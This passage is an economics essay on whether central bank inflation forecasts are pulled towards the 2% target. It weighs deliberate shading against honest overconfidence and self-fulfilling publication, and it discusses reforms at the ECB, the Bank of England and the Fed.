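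War in the Middle East then pushed energy prices up again. If the June projections are right, inflation in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5 percentage points above what staff had projected a year earlier. Inflation was about 2% when they made that projection, so the miss was an ordinary error caused by a shock, not the result of a pull towards 2%. The ECB's remedies include later cut-off dates for its assumptions, better energy data and a review of how its models treat wages and inflation expectations.

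### An aim the ECB had not announced

The ECB never named the 1.8% figure used as the threshold. In 2018, Philipp Hartmann and Frank Smets estimated from the Governing Council's interest rate decisions that it was in practice aiming for 1.8%, and other researchers got similar results with different methods. If the projections leaned towards the ECB's aim, they did so before it had an exact public target. Of the 100 quarters in the study, 90 came before the ECB adopted the 2% target in July 2021, and excluding large errors removed much of the evidence from the years after.

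A pull therefore doesn't require an announced number. An aim that officials and staff share privately could be enough, and so could a habit of expecting inflation to return to its average, which was also a little below 2% for most of these years. The match with 1.8% is consistent with both explanations. It also isn't fully independent confirmation, since the 2021 version notes that the estimates of the ECB's aim came from the same confidential projections. If the projections always settle near 1.8%, that figure is likely to appear both as the apparent aim and as the level around which the errors change sign.

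Evidence on the explicit target will have to come from forecasts made since 2021 in quarters when inflation was clearly but not wildly above or below 2%. There have been few such quarters, but the energy shock of 2026 is adding some. In March, the ECB (2026) projected inflation of 2.0% in 2027. By June it had raised this to 2.3% and lowered its projection for 2028 from 2.1% to 2.0%. In two surveys that spring, private forecasters predicted 1.9% and 2.0% for 2028, so the ECB's projection was at most a tenth of a point closer to its target than theirs.

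## Telling objectivity from credibility

Private forecasters nearly agree with the ECB about inflation in 2028, but this may not be strong support for the ECB's projection. The forecasters probably did not work out their figures independently, and publishing a projection probably affects inflation.

### Two banks that make the same error

In the earlier example, the target is 2%, a shock would take inflation to 4% without a policy response, and the bank's planned rate rises offset half of the gap, so the honest forecast is 3%. Suppose the bank's economists know this, but the bank moves its published forecast 40% of the way to the target, to 2.6%.

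A second bank faces the same shock and plans the same rate rises. Its economists sincerely believe the rises will offset 0.7 of the gap, but they will offset only 0.5. Their forecast is 4 − 0.7 × 2, which is also 2.6%.

Inflation comes in at 3% in both countries, so both forecasts are 0.4 points too low. The forecasts would match after other shocks too. If inflation were heading for 0%, the honest forecast would be 1%, but both banks would publish 1.4%, which is 0.4 points too high. The standard regression gives a slope of about 1.67 for each bank, and collecting more forecasts will never let us tell the two banks apart.

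Either of them is already hard to tell from an honest bank. With shocks of the size assumed earlier, detecting a 0.4-point bias takes about 25 independent forecast errors, or fifty years of two-year forecasts.

### When the forecast changes inflation

So far, inflation has not reacted to the published figure. But firms that read 2.6% may raise prices by less than firms that read 3%, in which case the forecast helps to bring itself about. If publication closes a share f of the gap between the honest and the published figure, then:

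inflation = 3 − f × (3 − 2.6)

| Share of the gap closed (f) | Inflation | Forecast error | Slope in the standard regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| Half | 2.8% | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| All | 2.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

The slopes are correct only if the bank always shades by 40% and the public always reacts in the same way. When publication closes half of the gap, the bias is only 0.2 points, and an outsider would need about 100 independent forecast errors to detect it. When publication closes the whole gap, the shaded forecast comes true except for later surprises, so it passes every test of bias. The overconfident bank's forecast also comes true, and its economists will attribute the announcement's effect to their interest rates.

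In that last case, the first bank may no longer be shading its forecast. If it knows that publishing 2.6% will produce 2.6%, it can sincerely call that its best estimate. But it could say the same of 2.2% or 3%, since the public would make either come true. All three forecasts would be equally accurate, so the bank's choice among them is a policy decision.

If publishing a lower forecast moves inflation only part of the way towards it, only one forecast is honest. When a forecast of 3% would lead to inflation of 3%, any lower forecast would be too low. The bank could reduce inflation a little by forecasting 2.6%, but it would expect inflation to stay above that figure.

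### How far private forecasters follow

This effect is easiest to look for in private economists, because they read official projections and surveys record how their forecasts change. Hubert (2011), in *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, studied the central banks of Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. He tested whether last quarter's official forecast helped to predict this quarter's private forecast of the same outcome, after allowing for the previous private forecast and news in between. He also tested whether private forecasts helped to predict official ones.

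In data from 1999 to 2007 for five countries, official inflation forecasts influenced private ones in Sweden, the United Kingdom and Japan. Private forecasts did not clearly influence official ones in any of the five. The journal version, *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (Hubert, 2015), finds that official forecasts influenced private inflation forecasts in all five countries.

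The journal version concludes that central banks' influence on private forecasters did not come from greater accuracy. In the 2011 version, only Sweden's central bank was more accurate than private forecasters. Hubert's other explanation is that official forecasts contain information that outsiders lack, or hints about future interest rates. He argues that following a more accurate forecaster moves expectations towards what is going to happen, whereas following such a signal can move them towards a figure that comes true only because people expect it.

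Hubert finds a similar influence in the United States. In *The Influence and Policy Signalling Role of FOMC Forecasts* (2015), he shows that Fed officials' published inflation forecasts affect private ones, and that the effect does not come through current changes in the Fed's interest rate. In *FOMC Forecasts as a Focal Point for Private Expectations*, he also finds that publishing these forecasts narrows disagreement among private forecasters about the current year's inflation.

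The most useful estimates of how far private forecasts move towards a central bank's come from Poland, where the bank has a 2.5% inflation target and publishes projections made by its staff. In *The role of central bank forecasts in uncertain times*, Kotłowski (2023) used a monthly survey of economists at commercial banks and other financial firms to compare their median inflation forecasts just before and just after each projection from 2005 to 2023. On average, the economists closed 44% of the gap to the official figure for the current year and 37% for the next year, but only 13% for two years ahead. He suggests that their two-year forecasts stay closer to the target.

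Responses varied considerably around these averages. In their forecasts for two years ahead, private economists hardly reacted to the projection when inflation was low, but closed 21% of the gap when it was high. They closed 32% when newspapers reported unusually high uncertainty about economic policy. An official forecast therefore has the most influence when a central bank would be most tempted to skew it.

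Kotłowski allowed for surprises in the inflation data, the exchange rate and energy prices, but not for everything else that private economists learned between the two surveys. Some of that would have moved them towards the bank's figure anyway, so the shares are probably somewhat high.

Other results are weaker. Binder and Sekkel describe a study of eight inflation-targeting central banks in which private economists changed their interest-rate forecasts after new guidance about future rates, but not after revisions to the banks' economic projections. Kotłowski cites research on Chile that found an effect only on short-term inflation forecasts, and research on Brazil, Mexico and Poland that found an effect on growth forecasts but not on inflation forecasts.

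Even if we accept the Polish figures, they imply that a forecast can only partly fulfil itself. Suppose firms expect whatever private economists forecast, and inflation moves one for one with what firms expect, as in the misreporting model. If private economists close 13% of the 0.4-point gap, inflation falls from 3% to 2.95%. If they close 32%, it falls to about 2.87%. In both cases, the bank's published forecast of 2.6% is still too low by more than a quarter of a point.

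Firms probably follow central bank forecasts less closely than that. In *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues surveyed managers in New Zealand after 25 years of inflation targeting. The managers did not know who ran the central bank or what its objectives were, and they were poorly informed about recent inflation. Ahrens and colleagues found large effects in the laboratory, but their participants' main task was to forecast inflation. A real two-year projection is unlikely to fulfil itself completely, though the possibility is a useful warning about what tests can detect.

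### Agreement and disagreement with private forecasts

A central bank's influence on private forecasts can be too weak to move inflation much and still make those forecasts a poor check on its own. Suppose private economists expect 3% inflation next year and the bank publishes a forecast of 2.6%. If they close 37% of the gap, as in Poland, they will forecast about 2.85% in the next survey. If the bank repeats its figure in two more projections and they respond the same way each time, they will forecast 2.7%. An outsider who compares the forecasts then will find them a tenth of a point apart and may conclude that the private economists have confirmed the bank's figure.

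The problem could get worse as a central bank's reputation improves, because its critics may become less independent. Hubert points out that private economists who trust a bank's forecasts have less reason to spend money on producing their own, and he cites an argument by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin that public information can crowd out independent sources.

Private economists can also agree with the bank because they all rely on the target. In the euro area, Lyziak and Paloviita (2016) found that after the financial crisis the ECB's projections became more important for short- and medium-term private forecasts, while its inflation target became less so. Kotłowski cites later work by the same pair, which found that the target matters more relative to the projection the further ahead people forecast. The private forecasts for 2028 may thus have been close to the ECB's because economists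 relied on its projection, relied on its target, or studied the evidence and agreed, and we can't tell which from the closeness of the figures alone.

Disagreement is more informative, because it occurs despite the official forecast's influence on private economists. The best example is Japan, whose central bank adopted a 2% target in 2013 after years of very low inflation. Hattori, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the bank's inflation forecasts then shifted upwards and became less accurate relative to private ones. Its growth forecasts did not deteriorate in the same way. Private economists discounted the shift, which suggests that they thought the official inflation forecasts were too high.

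The Bank of Japan's case is closer to a clean before-and-after test than most comparisons between countries, and the shift was in the direction that critics of targets would predict. It shows that private economists can spot a lean towards the target when inflation stays on one side of it. It doesn't show that anyone at the bank disbelieved its forecasts. The bank greatly expanded its bond purchases at about the same time, and its officials may have sincerely expected them to work.

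### The target as a forecast

If a 2% inflation target is credible, 2% may be a very good forecast. Diron and Mojon tested this idea for seven countries and the euro area in *Are inflation targets good inflation forecasts?* (2008). Their target forecast was the same every quarter. It was the official target where there was one, the middle of the range where there was only a target range, and 1.9% for the euro area. They compared it with five statistical forecasts: last year's inflation, average inflation over the past five years and three kinds of autoregression. The comparison starts two years after each target took effect, or in 1995 for the earliest adopters, and ends in 2007.

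These are the average misses for forecasts two years ahead, in percentage points. The last column uses the best of the five statistical forecasts in each case, which favours the statistical methods because nobody could have known in advance which would be most accurate.

| | Always forecasting the target | Best statistical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Canada | 0.65 | 0.97 |
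| Euro area | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| New Zealand | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Norway | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Sweden | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Switzerland | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom, 1995–2003 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| United Kingdom, 2004–2007 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

A statistical forecast was more accurate than the target only in Britain, where this held for both price indexes that the government used for its target. Two years ahead, the target also had a smaller average miss than the mean forecast of private economists in all five economies that Diron and Mojon could compare. The gap was wide in the euro area (0.27 against 0.41) and negligible in Sweden (0.65 against 0.67). One year ahead, private economists did better than the target in Britain and Switzerland.

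Diron and Mojon acknowledge that their samples are short. The comparison with private economists uses 13 yearly observations for three of the economies and seven for the other two. The period was also unusually calm, and a constant 2% forecast would have missed British inflation badly in 2022.

They see the results as evidence that central banks with targets succeeded in anchoring expectations. Their own figures for the United States make that less certain. The Fed had no official target at the time, yet a constant forecast of 2% for core inflation missed by 0.32 points two years ahead, slightly less than the 0.34 of the best statistical forecast. A constant 1.5%, the middle of what some observers took to be the Fed's comfort zone, missed by 0.49. So a constant can beat statistical forecasts wherever inflation is stable, provided that someone picks the right one, and a target's advantage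 is that the bank announces the constant beforehand.

These results support the defenders' point that an honest two-year forecast can equal the target. But a bank deserves credit for its economists' forecasting skill only if their forecasts are more accurate than the target itself, and the Bank of England's two-year forecasts from 2011 to 2019 were slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 2%.

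The target's accuracy also depends on whether people believe in it, or at least act as if they do. King (2022), in *Does New Zealand's inflation target anchor long-term expectations?*, tested whether survey forecasts converge on the target as the horizon lengthens. Aggregate forecasts did, as did those of most professional economists and financial-sector forecasters. The evidence for other groups was mixed, and business respondents seemed to pay more attention to the central bank's record on inflation. King suggests this could help explain spells of persistently low inflation, since people who look at the record come to expect low inflation to continue.

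New Zealand has changed its target several times, which allows a more direct test. *New Zealand's experience with changing its inflation target* (Lewis and McDermott, 2016) combines several surveys to estimate long-run expectations and finds that they moved immediately when the numerical target changed. *Targeting inflation expectations?* (Duggal, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, finds almost the opposite for countries adopting a target for the first time.

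Duggal used surveys of professional forecasters in 32 countries between 1991 and 2019 to compare countries that had just adopted an inflation target with those that had not yet adopted one. Expectations for inflation a year ahead hardly moved when the central bank announced the target or when it put the target into practice. Actual inflation fell by a small but statistically significant amount in the first three quarters after the target took effect. Duggal concludes that expectations follow inflation, and that a central bank builds credibility by delivering low inflation.

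The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Lewis and McDermott studied long-run expectations at a bank with a long record, while Duggal studied one-year expectations at banks with no record. A one-year forecast need not move much when a bank announces a target that it will take two years or more to reach. Duggal's method may also miss a slow change, because it measures how far expectations moved from the previous quarter, beyond forecasters' usual reaction to their recent errors. Extra declines of a tenth of a point a quarter would be too small to detect individually, but they would add up to almost a point over two years.

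If Duggal is broadly right, a bank that has just adopted a target cannot honestly forecast that public trust in the announcement will bring inflation down to it. Forecasts that rely on public trust are more reasonable at an established bank, though they then rely largely on the bank's past success. That record is a sound basis for a forecast until a shock is big enough to make people doubt it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

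Published forecasts and actual inflation can't distinguish the shading bank from the overconfident one, but other records could. This is what an outsider would find at each bank in the example if publication had no effect on inflation, with an honest bank added for comparison:

| Observation | Honest bank | Shading bank | Overconfident bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
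| Error when inflation is heading for 4% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error when inflation is heading for 0% | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Forecast at a constant interest rate | 4% | 4%, unless the bank shades this too | 4% |
| Archived model run before judgement | 3% | 3% | 2.6% if the fault is in the model, 3% if it is in the judgement |
| Confidential forecast | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

Outsiders can check for themselves whether a central bank's forecast errors depend on the state of the economy. If the errors change sign as inflation crosses the target, that is evidence against any claim by the bank that it makes the best use of its information. The ECB's projections show part of this pattern, though wrong assumptions about oil and other prices account for some of it.

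An outsider could also sort the errors by how much the bank changed its interest rate. Suppose the honest forecast is 3% and the bank leaves its rate alone because output is weak. A bank that merely overrates the effect of its interest rate will correctly forecast 3%, since it isn't relying on a rate change. A bank that shades towards the target will still publish 2.6%. Errors that are just as large when the rate doesn't change therefore point to shading, or to too much trust in the public's expectations. Kanngiesser and Willems took a step in this direction by testing whether interest rates predicted the Bank of England's errors, and they found no sign that the Bank had overrated the effect of its rate.

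**Forecasts at a constant interest rate** show how much the bank expects its rate changes to affect inflation. If the bank in the example plans to raise its rate by two points, the honest forecast implies that each point lowers inflation by 0.5 of a point, and the 2.6% forecast implies 0.7. Outside economists can compare these figures with their own estimates. If inflation is well above target and the constant-rate forecast also returns to 2%, the bank cannot be relying on future rate rises and must be counting on the shock to fade or on the public's trust.

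A forecast that assumes a constant interest rate has no reason to equal the inflation target, so it gives researchers more variation to test. But they need a model to adjust the outcome for the rates the bank actually set. The method is also of little use when markets expect rates to stay the same. Binder and Sekkel cite a study by Malte Knüppel and Guido Schultefrankenfeld, who found that the choice between constant and market rates made little difference to the accuracy of the Bank of England's forecasts.

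**Archived model runs.** A model run saved before staff adjusted it shows whether a forecast's lean towards the target came from their judgement or from the model. If the model forecast inflation of 3% and the published forecast was 2.6%, the difference is judgement. One such adjustment proves nothing, because the staff may have known something the model left out. A long series of adjustments that moved forecasts towards the target from both above and below, without making them more accurate, would be strong evidence of a pull, even if the staff believed each one was right. If the unadjusted run already forecast 2.6%, the lean comes from an assumption in the model, as when COMPASS fixed long-run expectations at 2%.

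The archive has to include the model as it was on the day of the forecast, not a later version like the one in the Bank of England's rerun of COMPASS.

Confidential forecasts are the most direct evidence on deliberate shading. If the staff privately expected 3% inflation but the bank published 2.6%, and the committee assumed the same interest rates and had no later news, somebody chose to publish a lower number. The interest-rate condition is hard to meet, which is one reason the Fed's two sets of forecasts have not settled the matter. If the confidential and published forecasts match, deliberate shading of the published figure is unlikely, though both may still lean towards the target.

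The confidential record also matters most when publication closes the whole gap. The published forecast then misses only because of surprises, so its errors don't reveal what happened. Only a document written before publication, with the 3% forecast in it, would show that the bank had expected higher inflation and relied on its announcement to bring it down.

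## Who should make the forecast and what should be published

Archives can show, years later, whether a central bank skewed a forecast, but most reformers would rather change who makes the forecasts or what the bank publishes. The best-known proposals are the 12 recommendations in Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England. They aim to improve the Bank's data, software and models, help the Monetary Policy Committee learn from its errors, and explain its decisions more clearly to the public. The Bank committed to acting on all 12.

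Coroneo explains that Bernanke wants the Bank of England to keep detailed records of its judgemental adjustments, so that it can later see which ones contributed to errors. If the Bank also published these records, outsiders would have evidence they now lack and could check whether the adjustments lean towards the target.

### Leaving the forecast to the staff

Bernanke found that policymakers at comparable central banks are generally less involved in constructing the forecast than the MPC is. Coroneo suggests leaving it entirely to the staff. The MPC could then concentrate on managing inflation risks, and the staff could use the interest rates that their model implies without revealing what MPC members plan to do. She expects this to allow more open discussion of forecast errors.

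Delegating the forecast to staff would stop policymakers from putting their preferences into it directly, for example by adding a judgement to signal where policy should go, as Taylor says the MPC has at times done. But the ECB's staff are already responsible for its projections, and those were still too low when inflation was high. Delegation also wouldn't change a model that assumes the public trusts the target, or stop economists from checking an awkward result more carefully than a convenient one.

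It also reduces accuracy, because the staff may not know what the committee intends. Coroneo cites research by Guisinger and colleagues, who found that the Fed's past advantage in forecasting inflation came from knowing its own intentions, while investors had to predict both the shocks and the Fed's response. In the earlier example of a shock pushing inflation towards 4%, staff would forecast 3% if they assumed that policy would offset half of the gap to the target. If the committee privately plans to offset three-quarters of the gap, the best forecast is 2.5%, but only the committee knows enough to make it.

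Coroneo cites Ellison and Sargent as a counterargument to her own proposal, because they hold that policymakers' forecasts contain more strategic and policy content than staff forecasts do. A related objection is that officials are accountable for their decision and can't explain it with a forecast they disagree with. If the staff project 2% and the committee raises rates because it expects 3%, the public needs to see the 3% forecast. South Africa's central bank has had this problem, since its committee has set rates well above those assumed in the published forecast.

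Coroneo recommends the central banks of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand as models. They are better examples of forecasts built on a policy path that responds to the economy than of full delegation. In Canada the Governing Council publishes its own forecast. In Sweden the executive board decides the forecast, and Svensson repeatedly entered formal reservations against the majority's version when he was a deputy governor there.

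The Bank of England's old process mixed staff projections with the views of MPC members, and Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* pointed out that the result might be a projection nobody believed. If five of the nine members expect inflation of 2.8% and four expect 1.6%, their average is about 2.3%, which none of them expects and which is closer to the 2% target than either group's figure. Averaging can therefore pull a forecast towards the target even when every member gives an honest forecast.

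Under the new process, a majority of members need only accept the staff's projection as a reasonable baseline. Since November 2025 the minutes have carried a statement from each member, which makes disagreement easier to see. But "reasonable" is a loose standard, and a member who thinks the baseline is half a point too low can still accept it. If members gave their own figures wherever they differed from the staff's, outsiders could check within a few years whether the committee's forecasts tended towards 2%.

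### Publishing the bank's own interest rate path

A forecast of 2% tells readers little if they don't know what the bank expects to do to achieve it. Norway, Sweden and New Zealand deal with this by publishing the central bank's own projected interest rates. The Fed comes close with its officials' rate projections. The median projections from the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) in June and from the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) in September show why the interest rates matter:

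| Median projection | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2026 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Inflation, 2027 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Policy rate, end of 2026 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Policy rate, end of 2027 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Officials' inflation projections hardly changed over the summer, but their rate projections show they had come to think it would take a policy rate half a point higher at the end of 2027 to get the same inflation. A reader who saw only the inflation figures would have missed this. The outlook for growth also improved slightly, but the main change was in the rate projections. The medians don't describe any one official's view.

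A published interest rate path also makes it harder to blame a forecast miss on policy. For much of the 2010s, Sweden's central bank projected interest rate rises that it kept postponing. Policy was looser than its forecasts had assumed, which should have raised inflation, yet inflation stayed below target. Outsiders could see from the path that the bank had been too confident that inflation would return to target, but not whether it had believed its own forecasts.

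The usual objection to publishing a rate path is that officials will feel bound by it. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), cited by Coroneo, found that policymakers in New Zealand and Norway appeared to be constrained by their most recent rate forecasts. Steil and Schuster similarly argue that Fed officials have an incentive to vote for the rates they forecast even after newer data have discredited those forecasts.

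The harm depends on how bound officials feel by their earlier projections. Suppose a bank has projected raising rates by two points, news then justifies three, and officials give the old path a weight of one quarter. They will raise rates by 2.75 points. If each point lowers inflation by half a point, inflation ends up about an eighth of a point too high. Fed officials don't seem to have felt very bound in 2026, since their median projection for the end of 2027 moved by half a point in three months. Warsh told reporters in June that his colleagues did not feel bound by the projections they had submitted.

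Coroneo also lists benefits that critics of the Fed's projections tend to leave out. Studies have found that publishing officials' rate projections reduced investors' uncertainty about future policy, and that the projections add information to the economic forecasts. These benefits require only that the projections show how officials expect to respond, even if the rate forecasts are inaccurate several quarters ahead, as the New Zealand evidence suggests they will be.

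Bernanke did not recommend that the Bank of England publish its own version of the Fed's projections. He thought that disclosing members' rate forecasts, individually or together, could be "highly consequential" and left the question for later. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* described his position as advice to consider an in-house rate projection. Readers of the Bank's headline forecast therefore still have to infer the MPC's plans from how far the forecast is from the inflation target.

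### Scenarios beside the central forecast

Bernanke's alternative was to put less weight on the central forecast and publish scenarios with it. A scenario shows what would happen if an assumption turned out differently. Publishing scenarios is the most direct remedy for overconfidence because it can reveal assumptions that readers can't see in a single number. In the earlier example of an energy shock, inflation the next year was 2% or 4%, depending on whether the public still trusted the target. A bank that publishes both figures shows readers that its 2% forecast depends on that trust.

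The scenarios are more informative when each has its own interest rate path. Bernanke suggested that the staff could work out the policy response in consultation with the MPC, using the committee's past behaviour, a policy rule or a calculation of the best policy. Fed officials already reason in this way. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June, most of them described scenarios in which inflation soon began to fall and rates could be held or cut. Most also described scenarios in which inflation persisted and rates would probably have to rise, though the minutes give no figures for either kind of scenario.

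Scenarios also reveal a problem with the central forecast. The Fed asks its officials for the most likely outcome, and the Bank of England has long published a most likely path. The most likely outcome can differ from the probability-weighted average. If there is a 70% chance of 2% inflation and a 30% chance of 4%, the most likely outcome is 2% but the average is 2.6%. A bank that honestly published 2% in these conditions would underpredict inflation by 0.6 percentage points on average and fail the standard test of bias.

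Projecting the most likely outcome may explain some of the underprediction when inflation is high, because the risks are often on the upside at those times. Warsh described inflation risks that way in September. Readers can also easily read too much into such a projection. In June, Warsh stressed that his colleagues' forecasts were only more likely than their other scenarios, not more likely than not to come true. The same explanation would account for the overprediction of the 2010s only if the risks had been on the downside for years.

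The main drawback of scenarios is that they make it hard to hold a bank accountable for its accuracy. If a bank publishes scenarios of 2% and 4% without saying how likely each is, researchers have no best estimate from which to measure an error. A bank could also slant its message by choosing which scenarios to show. Coroneo warns that the omitted scenarios may matter for policy, that publishing many scenarios would dilute the message, and that investors might come to ignore the central forecast.

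She would therefore keep forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, such as the Bank of England's fan charts, which show widening bands of uncertainty around a central path. Bernanke wanted to drop the fan charts because their conceptual foundations were weak and the public paid them little attention. Publishing both scenarios and probabilities seems better for objectivity, because scenarios reveal the assumptions, while probabilities allow outsiders to check the forecast afterwards.

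Other central banks are divided about how much weight to give the central forecast. *Monetary policy decision-making and communication under high uncertainty* (Amaral, Avalos and Shim, 2025) reports a survey of 12 central banks, mostly in the Americas. About half of those that answered rely more on alternative scenarios when uncertainty is extreme, and several gave the pandemic as an example. The other half think the central forecast remains as important or becomes more so, because firms and households look to it for guidance.

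Laboratory evidence gives the second group some support. Publishing a projection gave people a common number to follow and steadied inflation. But when people follow the published number, a biased forecast can partly come true. A bank that published several scenarios instead of a central forecast would reduce that risk, but it would probably lose some influence over expectations.

The Bank of England has added scenarios but has so far kept its forecast. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its baseline, one with weaker spending and one with more persistent inflation. Its November 2026 report still contained a central projection.

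### Publishing less

Warsh wants the Fed to move in the other direction. According to Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026), he said at his Senate confirmation hearing in April 2026 that he did not believe in forward guidance, meaning official hints about future interest rates. At his first meeting as chairman in June, the committee dropped forward guidance from its statement. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* reports that the new statement was 130 words long, compared with the usual 300 to 400. The minutes show that a majority of officials saw advantages in a shorter statement, and some welcomed a wider review.

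His main argument is about how the forecast affects everyone else. He said in June that market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and that this information is lost when investors merely reflect back what the Fed has told them. Private forecasters who follow official projections create the same problem, because the bank learns little from their agreement. If the Fed published no forecast, investors and private forecasters would have more independent views, and officials would have no public number to skew.

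Publishing nothing would not make the Fed's forecasts better, though. Officials would still act on a view of future inflation that could lean towards 2%, and outsiders would be less likely to detect the lean. Steil and Schuster could criticise the officials' projections only because the Fed publishes them. Without those projections, researchers would eventually see the staff forecasts but would have nothing from the officials to compare them with.

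Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, sides with Warsh on the "dots", the chart of officials' rate projections. She argues that the Fed has been a bad forecaster for a while and that the chart is more trouble than it is worth. But if the Fed scrapped the dots and kept the inflation projections, it would keep the less informative part. Between June and September, officials changed their rate projections but not their inflation projection for 2027.

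Warsh's decision not to submit a projection also affected the published median. Saphir reported that of the 18 officials who submitted projections in June, nine expected to need higher rates by the end of 2026, eight expected no change and one wanted a cut. The median therefore fell halfway between no change and a single quarter-point rise, at 3.75%, which the Fed rounded to 3.8%. A projection from Warsh would have moved it to about 3.6% or 3.9%. The public did not learn whether he expected to need higher rates, and three months later the committee raised them by a quarter of a point.

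As of early December 2026, the Fed still publishes its projections, including the dots. The latest set came out in September, and the next is due later in December. Warsh submitted nothing in September either, though he read out his colleagues' medians. Whether the Fed keeps publishing projections may depend on a task force on communications. Its leaders are Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington, Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). Warsh said in June that he hoped most of his five task forces would finish by the end of the year. He has ruled out any change to the 2% target for now.

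In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) accepts part of Warsh's case but would keep the forecasts. He separates commitments about future interest rates from communication about forecasts and about how the bank would react to events. Commitments became a problem after the pandemic, when supply shocks pushed up inflation and promises of low rates risked delaying the response to it. He would replace these commitments with guidance that depends on circumstances and uses specific scenarios.

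Adrian and Warsh agree that markets should move in response to economic data, but they differ on what happens when a central bank explains less. Warsh thinks investors will spend less effort guessing how the Fed will react. Adrian wants the bank to explain its likely reactions. He worries about volatility caused by changing views of what policymakers intend, which he considers less informative and more disruptive than volatility caused by data. Investors have to form some view of future rates to price a bond, so explaining less seems unlikely to stop them from guessing.

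Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends that the Fed publish each official's rate path beside that official's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth, and name the official. Readers can't tell now whether the officials who project 2% inflation are the ones who project high rates. Linking the figures would show how much each official relies on interest rates to bring inflation down, and how much on the shock fading or the public's trust.

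The case for publishing officials' names is weaker. Names would let outsiders see sooner whose judgement had held up, but named officials might stay close to the median to avoid embarrassment, or shape their forecasts to please an audience. Evidence from the 1990s suggests that some officials exaggerated their forecasts even when the public would not see their names for a decade, and nobody knows whether faster disclosure would discourage or encourage exaggeration. Publishing the linked forecasts without names would provide most of the benefit and avoid the risk.

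### Forecasters outside the bank

Governments have a similar problem with forecasts of their own budgets. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average about both growth and budget balances. The bias was larger at longer horizons and in booms. It was also larger in euro-area countries, whose governments had promised to keep deficits below 3% of national income, so a numerical limit seems to have encouraged overly optimistic forecasts. Frankel considered Chile a better model because panels of independent experts there estimate the long-run growth and copper prices on which the budget depends. In 2010 Britain moved forecasting from the finance ministry to the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which also judges whether the government is on course to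 meet its budget targets.

The parallel with central banks is imperfect because the OBR doesn't set taxes or spending. It takes the government's announced policies as given, so it can forecast a missed target and leave ministers to respond. An outside inflation forecaster would have to guess how the central bank would respond to the forecast. If it assumed that the bank would do whatever was necessary to meet its target, it would forecast inflation close to 2%. If it assumed the interest rates that markets expect, as the OBR does for its own inflation forecasts, its forecast would depend on investors' guesses. The central bank would still need its own forecast to set rates. Independence doesn't prevent honest overconfidence either. For years after 2010, the OBR kept forecasting that British productivity growth would return to its old rate, and growth kept falling short.
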